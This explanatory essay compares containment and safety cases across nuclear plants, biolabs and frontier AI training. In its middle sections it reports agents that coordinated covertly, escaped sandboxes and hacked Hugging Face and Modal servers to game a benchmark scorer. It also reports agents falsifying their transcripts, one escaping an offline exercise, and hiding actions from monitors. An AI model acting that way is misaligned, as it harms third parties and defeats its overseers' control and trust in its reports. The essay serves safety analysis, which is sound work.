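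Laboratories also depend on inactivation, which means killing the organism so that material can leave containment. They do this routinely because scientists elsewhere want to study the samples. Power stations have no equivalent, since nobody can stop spent fuel from being radioactive.

In August 2007, cattle on a farm in Surrey, England, caught foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads so fast among livestock that governments slaughter whole herds to stop it. Laboratories had kept this strain since the 1960s. A few miles away, at Pirbright, a government-funded research institute and the vaccine manufacturer Merial shared a site, and both were working with the strain.

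Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that the virus had most likely escaped through the drains. Merial grew the virus in very large volumes and treated its waste water with acid, which killed much but not all of the virus. The water then ran through underground pipes to the institute's plant for a final treatment. The pipes were old and cracked, with tree roots growing into them, and the manholes were unsealed. After heavy rain in July, contaminated water probably got into the soil, and construction lorries carried the mud onto the road that passes the farm.

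The pipes were part of the containment because they ran between two stages of treatment, but nobody maintained them that way. The institute owned them and Merial used them, and years of discussions about replacing them had produced no agreement on who would pay. The disease reached eight sites before vets stamped it out, and it cost farmers and the government well over £100 million.

In June 2014 a scientist in a high-containment CDC laboratory in Atlanta was preparing anthrax bacteria for colleagues who wanted to test a quick way of identifying them. The colleagues worked in BSL-2 rooms, so the bacteria had to be dead. The scientist treated them with acid and put some of the treated material on a culture plate. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so the laboratory sent the samples out. The plate stayed in the incubator by chance for another week, and then somebody noticed bacteria growing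 on it.

CDC initially counted about 75 staff as possibly exposed, though none fell ill. Its inquiry found that the laboratory had no approved written procedure for the job. The scientist had borrowed a method from work on other bacteria, but anthrax forms spores, which survive treatments that kill ordinary cells. A harmless strain would also have worked.

Both escapes happened without a cabinet, filter or wall failing. At Pirbright, the weak point was plumbing that people did not think of as part of containment. In Atlanta, people believed the sample was dead because a test had ended too soon.

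### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Most had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. OpenAI had also left off the protections it uses on its public models, to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents could still install ordinary software from a shared internal store.

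According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some of these had no solution, which the test's designers had not realised. The agents rarely gave up on them. On 8 July one agent left a request for help in the shared store, others found it, and agents began using the store as a message board. About 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198. On the same day, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the store's software and reached the internet.

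Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board. By 13 July, these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of them.

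The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But some had read the test's published description and inferred that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They tried to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

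The agents used publicly exposed login details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

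The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI records, shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task. One stopped for this reason, but after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it resumed as though someone had authorised the attack. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to catch this earlier. During training in May, agents began leaving each other notes in the store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents using the store as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the store offline. OpenAI spent the next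 two days closing the holes it had found, but its incident leaders did not grasp what the message board meant. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again a day later.

The shared store resembles the drains at Pirbright. OpenAI had installed it partly to keep agents off the internet, by letting them fetch software from it instead of from public sites. But it served many sandboxes and had its own internet connection, so a flaw in it could compromise all of them. The decision of 27 June is harder to attribute to engineering, because staff had diagnosed the problem correctly and still let the run continue.

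OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible and rather damning, because OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs but hadn't applied such monitoring to this test. The estimate is somewhat optimistic, though, because OpenAI tuned its monitors after the event to recognise this kind of behaviour.

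The outside investigation has limits too. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the events in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public material. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but they acknowledge that their wish for companies to invite outsiders in again affected some of their editorial decisions. Unlike pathogens, AI agents can also falsify records of their own activity, and the investigators found such falsification, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked.

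### OpenAI's rebuilt containment

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models with code or internet tools on its research clusters, then gradually allowed the work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for the slowdown: a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

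A similar but smaller incident followed a month later, on 20 September, when an agent was doing a search exercise that was supposed to run entirely offline. It couldn't find the answer, so it probed its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that it tested the chatbot with a simple question about France and then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The monitoring worked and a person acknowledged the alert, but the automatic stop failed and staff were unsure whether the run should have ended. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

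OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three nested barriers: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. For tasks that need the web, OpenAI has built a collection of stored pages, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* calls an "offline world".

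Monitoring runs alongside these barriers. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has also recommended keeping agents' records in a form nobody can alter. This is a sensible response to the falsified transcripts.

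The last piece is a central stop switch called Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November. Every research job has an identity number, and before the model produces any output for a job, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the check doesn't rely on the job's own code, which researchers change constantly, and that if Control Room breaks down, every request fails. Many reactors are fail-safe in a similar way. Electromagnets hold up the control rods, so a power cut drops the rods into the core and ends the chain reaction.

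The 35 seconds in the headlines is the longest delay between an instruction to stop and the end of the model's output, but someone or something must first decide to give that instruction. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If every step takes the full time allowed, the total is about an hour. That is far shorter than the eleven days for which agents had free access to the internet in July, but a few hundred agents working in parallel can do a lot in an hour. Control Room also stops only the model, so a program that an agent has already started on someone else's server will keep running.

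Both OpenAI's own attack teams and outside reviewers have found weaknesses in the new arrangement. After July, the company kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports OpenAI's finding that AI agents assigned to attack the system gained limited internet access through almost every one of these connections. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told the two organisations it fixed the weaknesses affecting its production protections, but they have not verified this.

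### How the three hazards differ

Unlike steam and viruses, AI models can look for ways around a barrier, though until recently they mostly didn't. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A barrier that is adequate for one model can therefore be useless for its successor.

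On the other hand, AI developers can change how their hazard behaves, while engineers can't change how steam behaves. OpenAI found that giving a model the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These fairly simple measures might still not have been enough in July, because a hundredfold cut would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

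AI looks most like biology in that a thief can copy stolen model weights, just as they can grow more of a stolen microbe. But a frontier model is less self-sufficient than a foot-and-mouth virus, because it needs many expensive chips to run, while the virus needs only a host animal such as a cow.

The July incident also involved a kind of escape that reactors and laboratories don't have. Fission products and viruses have to leave the building to do harm outside it, but the agents did harm through commands that took effect on Hugging Face's servers while the models behind them ran as part of OpenAI's own tests. AI developers therefore have to guard one boundary around the weights and another around everything the model can reach through a network, which encrypting the weights doesn't protect.

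Engineers have long understood the physics of concrete and steel, so Sandia could learn something about a full-sized containment by building one at quarter scale. Software has no design pressure, and a sandbox can't be made three times stronger than it needs to be, because it can withstand a million attempts and then fail completely on the next through one unknown flaw. Layers help if they don't share a weakness. OpenAI says it designed its new controls so that a single compromise would not give access to the internet. This is the right aim, but it is difficult to prove that layers are independent. Even physical separation can be incomplete. Engadget reports that OpenAI's attacking agents communicated through a processor they shared. Removing connections altogether probably comes closest to a concrete wall, because it also removes any unknown flaws in those connections.

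If containment fails, the ability to undo the release varies a lot. Nobody can gather up a radioactive plume, although much of it decays. Vets stopped the Pirbright outbreak by slaughtering animals and restricting movement, which worked because the cattle had owners and were kept in fields. AI has one advantage over both, because a developer can turn off a model that runs only on its own computers. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted its research model and restricted access to it. This did not undo what the agents had already done, which included copying some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. If a model's weights get out, the developer can no longer shut the model down, because anyone with a copy can make more.

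Containment also has to let the useful output through. This is easy for a reactor, because its heat passes through metal walls into clean water and the electricity leaves by cable, while the fuel can stay inside. A laboratory sends out knowledge, vaccines and inactivated samples. The problem is harder for an AI model, because much of what customers pay for is an agent that acts on the internet, using the same connection through which people fear it could escape.

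OpenAI maintains that models don't need the live internet for training or for most tests. Its offline pages may well be good enough for those purposes, but they can't be good enough for customers. The company says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own good behaviour, along with controls around it, once people are using it. It has also concluded that sandboxing alone should not be relied on for highly capable models. American reactor regulators made a similar change in 1967, when they stopped counting on the containment building and focused on preventing a meltdown. But they were relying on a pump and a water supply that engineers could test. The closest equivalent for AI is training a model not to misuse its access. Checking whether that training has worked is much like checking the anthrax plate after 24 hours, because a clean result is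 encouraging but may mean only that nobody has waited long enough.

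## How can anyone show that a dangerous system is safe enough?

Nuclear engineers can't test a reactor by letting it melt down, so they have to argue that it is safe before they start it. They arrange its protections in layers, calculate how often all the layers will fail together, and explain their reasoning in a document that other people can challenge. AI companies have adopted layered protections and begun to write these documents, but they have very few numbers for calculating how often all the layers will fail together.

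### Five levels of defence

The barriers around reactor fuel are only part of defence in depth, because something also has to protect the barriers. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, date the concept to the 1960s and early 1970s; all three work for the French electricity company EDF. It has since grown to five levels, which the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out:

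1. Cautious design and good construction keep the plant running normally.
2. Instruments detect a fault, such as a rising temperature, and automatic systems correct it.
3. Emergency systems handle the accidents in the design basis, such as a broken coolant pipe.
4. Staff limit an accident that has gone beyond the design basis, for instance by venting steam before it bursts the containment building.
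5. Authorities outside the plant protect the public. The French regulator ASNR lists shelter, evacuation, limits on local food and water, and iodine tablets, which fill the thyroid gland so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine.

Prevention comes first because engineers understand a plant best when it is running normally. The IAEA's advisers also insist that having several protections doesn't justify running a plant without one of them. A reactor whose shutdown system doesn't work has to stop, however good its containment building is. By that standard, OpenAI's staff should have ended the training run of 20 September as soon as the automatic stop failed, even though the monitoring was working.

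### Why layers fail together

Suppose a system has three layers of protection, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a single shared cause, such as a flood, that disables all three. The shared cause strikes once in 1,000 demands. The rest of each layer's failures, 0.009 per demand, are still independent, so the probability of losing everything is

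0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. The system is a thousand times less safe than it looked, although each layer performs exactly as well as before when engineers test it alone. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term, which is already below one in a million. Cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would make the system about ten times safer. That is why nuclear engineers put backup pumps in separate rooms and sometimes buy them from different manufacturers.

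Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) were early advocates of defence in depth for AI. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, they use a 1961 accident to show why a few layers of protection may not be enough. An American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. The accident defeated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, one through the fall and two through the break-up of the aircraft, and only a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

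Sometimes engineers can't provide an independent backup. For example, there is no reliable backup if a reactor's steel vessel suddenly bursts. In such cases the IAEA's advisers recommend better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck while three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, were running. The three reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but the emergency diesel generators started as designed, and the plant remained under control for about 50 minutes.

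Then a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, where the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, had planned for waves of about 6 metres. Seawater wrecked the cooling pumps on the shore and flooded the basements that held most of the generators, along with the switchboards that distributed their power. A few generators stood higher and stayed dry, but some were useless because their switchboards had flooded. Reactors 1 and 2 lost their batteries too, so the operators worked by torchlight with almost no instruments. Reactor 3's batteries lasted for more than a day.

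The fuel in reactor 1 began to melt that evening, and reactors 3 and 2 followed over the next three days. Hydrogen from the overheated cladding leaked out and blew apart the buildings around reactors 1 and 3. Some of reactor 3's hydrogen travelled through shared ventilation pipes into reactor 4's building and exploded there, though reactor 4 had no fuel in its core.

The flood had disabled the emergency cooling and most of what the staff needed to manage a severe accident. The earthquake and tsunami also damaged the roads and communications that officials needed for the evacuation. About 150,000 people eventually left their homes. At reactor 6, one air-cooled generator on higher ground kept running, and its switchboard still worked. Staff used the generator's power to cool reactors 5 and 6, and neither melted down.

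The IAEA's advisers warned in 1996 that a flood could cause an accident and also disable the means of dealing with it, but Japan's weak regulator had not made TEPCO prepare for a flood as large as the one that hit Fukushima. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists independence between levels of defence, margins beyond the design basis and the avoidance of cliff edges among the lessons of the Fukushima accident. A cliff edge is a point at which a slightly larger hazard does far more damage, as when water rises over the doorsill of a generator room.

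Veneau and colleagues think the accident confirmed the merits of defence in depth. The layers failed because they shared a basement, and the one generator located elsewhere saved two reactors, which supports their view. But after almost any accident, a supporter of the concept can say that the layers weren't independent enough. An analysis is useful only if it finds such shared weaknesses before an accident.

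### Calculating the chance of an accident

Probabilistic risk assessment is an attempt to show numerically that a system is safe enough. Analysts draw event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of grid power, and branches at each protection according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of both emergency generators, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If either of two faults would be enough, analysts add their probabilities, which is nearly right when both are small. If both faults are necessary, they multiply the probabilities, after allowing for shared causes.

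Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 30 years, both generators then fail once in 1,000 times, and the staff fail to restore cooling in time on one in ten of those occasions. This sequence damages the core with a frequency of

1/30 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/300,000 per year.

A full assessment adds up thousands of such sequences.

The first probabilistic risk assessment of whole nuclear plants was the Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed for the US government in 1975. The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In the summary, the team wrote that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a falling meteorite. This comparison left out later deaths from cancer, and critics also attacked the treatment of human error and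 of failures with a common cause. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't say whether the estimate was too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. It began with fairly ordinary faults, including a valve that stuck open, and grew worse when operators misread what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of the largest pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. The study was therefore more useful for ranking the dangers than for estimating the total risk, which is probably still true of most risk assessments.

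In 1986 the commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying suddenly in an accident, which for an American means roughly one extra chance in two million a year. It set a similar limit for cancer. Because deaths are hard to calculate, it uses two simpler targets in practice. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release that begins before people nearby can leave should happen less than once in 100,000. These are benchmarks for decisions, and a plant still has to meet the ordinary engineering rules. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) gives objectives ten times stricter for new plants, and repeats an older warning that much smaller values would be difficult to validate.

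Many of the failure rates come from routine work. Operators test their emergency generators about once a month and pool the results with other plants, so analysts can draw on many thousands of starts. Analysts estimate human error from simulators and judgement, and the frequency of great earthquakes from geology. Combining these estimates gets around a basic limit of testing. If a device has never failed in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million by testing alone would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. Analysts can reach such low figures only by combining the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to measure.

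The results are imperfect. Excluding early and experimental plants, the world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more often than the American target of one per 10,000. Before 2011, analysts usually assessed each reactor separately, so even a careful study could have missed the possibility of three reactors being damaged at once.

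### Escapes from laboratories

Laboratories have no equivalent of the monthly generator test. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of experiments that make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily. American BSL-3 laboratories working with select agents had recorded four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a wide outbreak, which gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

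Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory in Rotterdam did such experiments, replied in 2015 that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is lower than the other one by a factor of at least three million. Much of the gap arises because Fouchier multiplied together the reductions in risk he credited to successive precautions, much as in the one-in-a-million example above. The other estimate is based on only four infections, so the true rate could easily be half or double, and it may differ for other pathogens and laboratories. A 2016 assessment for NIH had to use human error rates from other industries, because hardly anyone had measured them in laboratories.

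### The numbers that AI lacks

Several groups have tried to adapt the nuclear method to AI. In 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, produced a workbook that assessors can use to trace the steps by which a system's abilities could cause harm, then roughly estimate the likelihood and severity. SaferAI, a French non-profit, divided cyberattacks into steps and asked experts to estimate how much AI assistance would raise the chance of success at each step, using scores on hacking tests as a guide. These models are a lot like event trees, but they use expert guesses where a nuclear analyst would use test records. They are probably most useful for showing which guess most affects the result.

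AI trials are cheap enough that a company can run three million of them, which no generator manufacturer could do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, mention a result of this kind from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator of AI models, who cut a model's rate of scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. But a model, unlike a generator, may know whether it is being tested. Nobody has good figures for how often a model misbehaves when it believes the situation is real, or how often a monitor misses an agent that is trying to hide. Test results also go out of date with the next model, while a generator's record stays useful for decades.

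A sandbox can also face far more demands than a reactor's backup systems. A reactor needs its emergency generators perhaps once in 30 years. If 50,000 agents each probe a sandbox 20 times during a training run, a sandbox that fails once in a million demands will let about one agent out. In July, one agent that found a way through could also tell the others. Nuclear analysts don't have to account for failures spreading in this way.

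### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The operator writes the case and the regulator tries to find fault with it. The operator can choose its own methods but must keep the case up to date from the start of design until the plant closes. British regulators generally expect the operator to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

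Every safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. An operator might claim that its reactor will stay cool if grid power fails. The argument might be that either of two generators is enough and that no single event can disable both. The evidence would include their test records and a flood study. Without the argument, a reader might accept the test records and never notice that both generators were in the same basement, where one flood could disable them.

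A badly written safety case can be worse than none, because people stop looking for hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards on their list unresolved.

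AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024. Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments the same year. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. As of 2026, no developer has published a convincing safety case.

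### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, a week after an agent got out of a supposedly offline exercise, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper calls for structured safety documents before any frontier model continues with reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each gain in model capability brings new complexity.

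The documents should cover the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. For alignment, The Indian Express reports that developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set the rates at which they will block a run. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the automatic graders, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to conceal what it is doing.

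The rules about people are closer to nuclear practice. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer, as 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. Their performance reviews depend partly on it. If somebody finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI is supposed to pause every run that relies on it.

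The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's release. That is still an advance, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European law, mainly covers models the company has already deployed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of listing risks one by one. Nuclear analysts have the same problem, since an event tree can't include a branch nobody thought of. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even when the barriers hold, which seems right, because any estimate of future escapes would need data on attempts.

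### What AI researchers left out

Feakins and colleagues, writing before these guidelines appeared, argue that AI researchers borrowed the name of the safety case but little of the method. Researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their success in other industries, but that justification fails unless they also adopt the methods behind that success.

Their main complaint is that most of the AI work they review deals with safety when a finished model is about to be released, and relies on tests that failed to find anything wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds into them, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. An AI developer could likewise record what dangerous material it removed from the training data, and why it chose one design over another that would have been harder to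 monitor.

They also found that arguments were missing. In one published example, researchers placed test results directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why those results were enough to support it. Other researchers proposed turning safety cases into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that is their main attraction.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July incident, has made a different criticism. He argues that writing safety cases is bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of gathering evidence about risk. Both can be right, and the Nimrod safety case is an example of the problem Greenblatt describes. OpenAI's written dissent should help if its author has enough time and standing to raise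 difficult objections.

Most of the York critique is persuasive, and OpenAI's guidelines answer part of it by starting the safety case during training. The critique's suggestions are less convincing. It proposes reducing the risk that a model helps with weapons through human feedback during training, followed by a second training method to reduce the remaining risk. Both act on the same model, so a prompt that defeats one may well defeat the other. The critique also suggests using the British cost test to handle a tiny chance of an infinitely bad outcome. But that test compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, and an infinite harm would justify any precaution, whatever its cost.

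### A sample case for one training run

Suppose a company wants to train a model on programming tasks for three weeks, with no connection to the internet. The company's top claim is that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. All the figures below are invented.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent will rarely try to leave its sandbox. | Training penalises cheating, and earlier versions seldom tried. | 2 attempts in 30,000 test tasks |
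| An agent that tries will not get out. | A sandbox, a virtual machine and a network barrier stand in the way. | AI attackers failed in all of 10,000 attempts |
| If an agent gets out, staff will stop it before it does serious harm. | Monitors read its actions and reasoning, and an unanswered alert stops the run. | Monitors caught 490 of 500 staged violations, and drills stopped the run within an hour |
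| **Weakest step:** the three protections will not fail together. | They work in different ways. | None |

The company could estimate the risk by multiplying three rates. An agent tries to escape once in 15,000 tasks, succeeds at most three times in 10,000 attempts, and evades the monitors one time in 50. That gives at most one undetected escape in 2.5 billion tasks, a rate almost anyone would accept.

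It would be wrong to believe that number. A model that recognises tests could behave well in the first set of trials. A company that uses its strongest models to attack its own systems may use copies of the same model as attackers in the second set, and these could hold back their best methods. The model could also write innocent-looking reasoning for the monitors. One trait would then undermine all the evidence, just as one flood reached all the switchboards. This is plausible. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning.

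OpenAI's own case for the September run at least had a second line of defence. OpenAI found that a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, caused the network barrier to fail, but the monitors still raised the alarm. To strengthen the weakest step, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. It could bring in human attackers and other companies' models, and physically disconnect the cluster so there is no network setting to get wrong.

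### Who has to prove what

Nuclear operators carry the burden of proof, but they now have a mature science to help them. In 1950 they didn't. Advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission therefore used a rule of thumb to keep the public at a distance of

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

where *R* is in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A modern reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need 17 miles. Nobody could calculate how often a reactor would fail, so the advisers limited how many people a failure could reach. Companies later built closer to towns by adding containment buildings.

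An AI developer can also limit the harm when it can't estimate the risk. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale to collect more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This approach puts the burden on the developer without requiring a probability that nobody can supply. It works less well if large models behave in ways that small ones don't, a complication OpenAI warns about.

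Mowshowitz quotes a stricter view from Sean Heelan, who thinks a company should train this way only if it can guarantee not to interfere with anyone else's systems. If that guarantee is hard to give, that is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage, provided the company can easily pay for it and does. His rule is more workable for ordinary break-ins, but it doesn't help with a loss of control, where the damage may have no limit.

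OpenAI's leaders now accept part of the principle. In December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that developers should show they have adequate protections before a model passes an agreed capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. In September, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI had said that the international standards it favours were not meant as a licensing system or compulsory approval before release.

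Requiring a developer to prove that its system is safe enough means little unless someone can reject the proof. At present only the developer's own leaders have that power, and they also want the model. An outsider could hold it even though the science is immature, because they can see that evidence is missing without knowing the probability of disaster. But the developer would have to delay its training run until it found the evidence, while its rivals might carry on. A nuclear operator faces the same delay without that worry, because every other reactor in the country needs a licence too.

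## What do stress tests and mock attacks reveal about nuclear plants and laboratories?

An operator who writes a safety case also supplies most of its evidence. That evidence is more convincing if somebody has tried hard to find the point at which the protections fail. The nuclear industry undergoes three kinds of test. Engineers calculate what would happen to a plant in a disaster worse than its designers planned for. Mock attackers storm the site on a date the guards know in advance. Investigators pose as customers or licence applicants to see whether anyone stops them. In biology, the best-known published tests target companies that sell DNA by post.

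### The European stress tests

Two weeks after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, the leaders of the European Union asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. National regulators drew up the specification for these "stress tests" through their joint body, ENSREG. The tests were calculations, unlike Sandia's physical experiments on model containments. They covered earthquakes, floods and extreme weather, the loss of electrical power and cooling, and the staff's ability to manage a severe accident.

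In the stress tests, analysts assumed that a blackout had happened, whatever the cause, and worked out how long staff would have to respond, rather than estimating how likely a blackout was, as they would in a probabilistic risk assessment. According to ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012), the core of a large pressurised water reactor would typically begin to overheat after one to four hours if staff did nothing. In some boiling water reactors, the type used at Fukushima, it would take 30 to 40 minutes. Plants usually had ways to gain time. For example, diesel-driven pumps that feed water to the steam generators could keep the fuel intact for more than three days.

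Under the specification, operators were also to look for cliff edges. For floods, they were to increase the assumed water level step by step above the design level until something important failed, then look for a remedy, such as raising the openings into rooms that house safety equipment.

Operators had from June to October 2011 to analyse their own plants and propose improvements. National regulators then checked the analyses, added requirements and reported by the end of the year. From January to April 2012, more than 70 reviewers examined the reports of 17 countries, including Switzerland and Ukraine. They sent over 2,000 written questions and visited each country in teams of eight. Reviewers could not join the team visiting their own country, and each team chose which plant to see.

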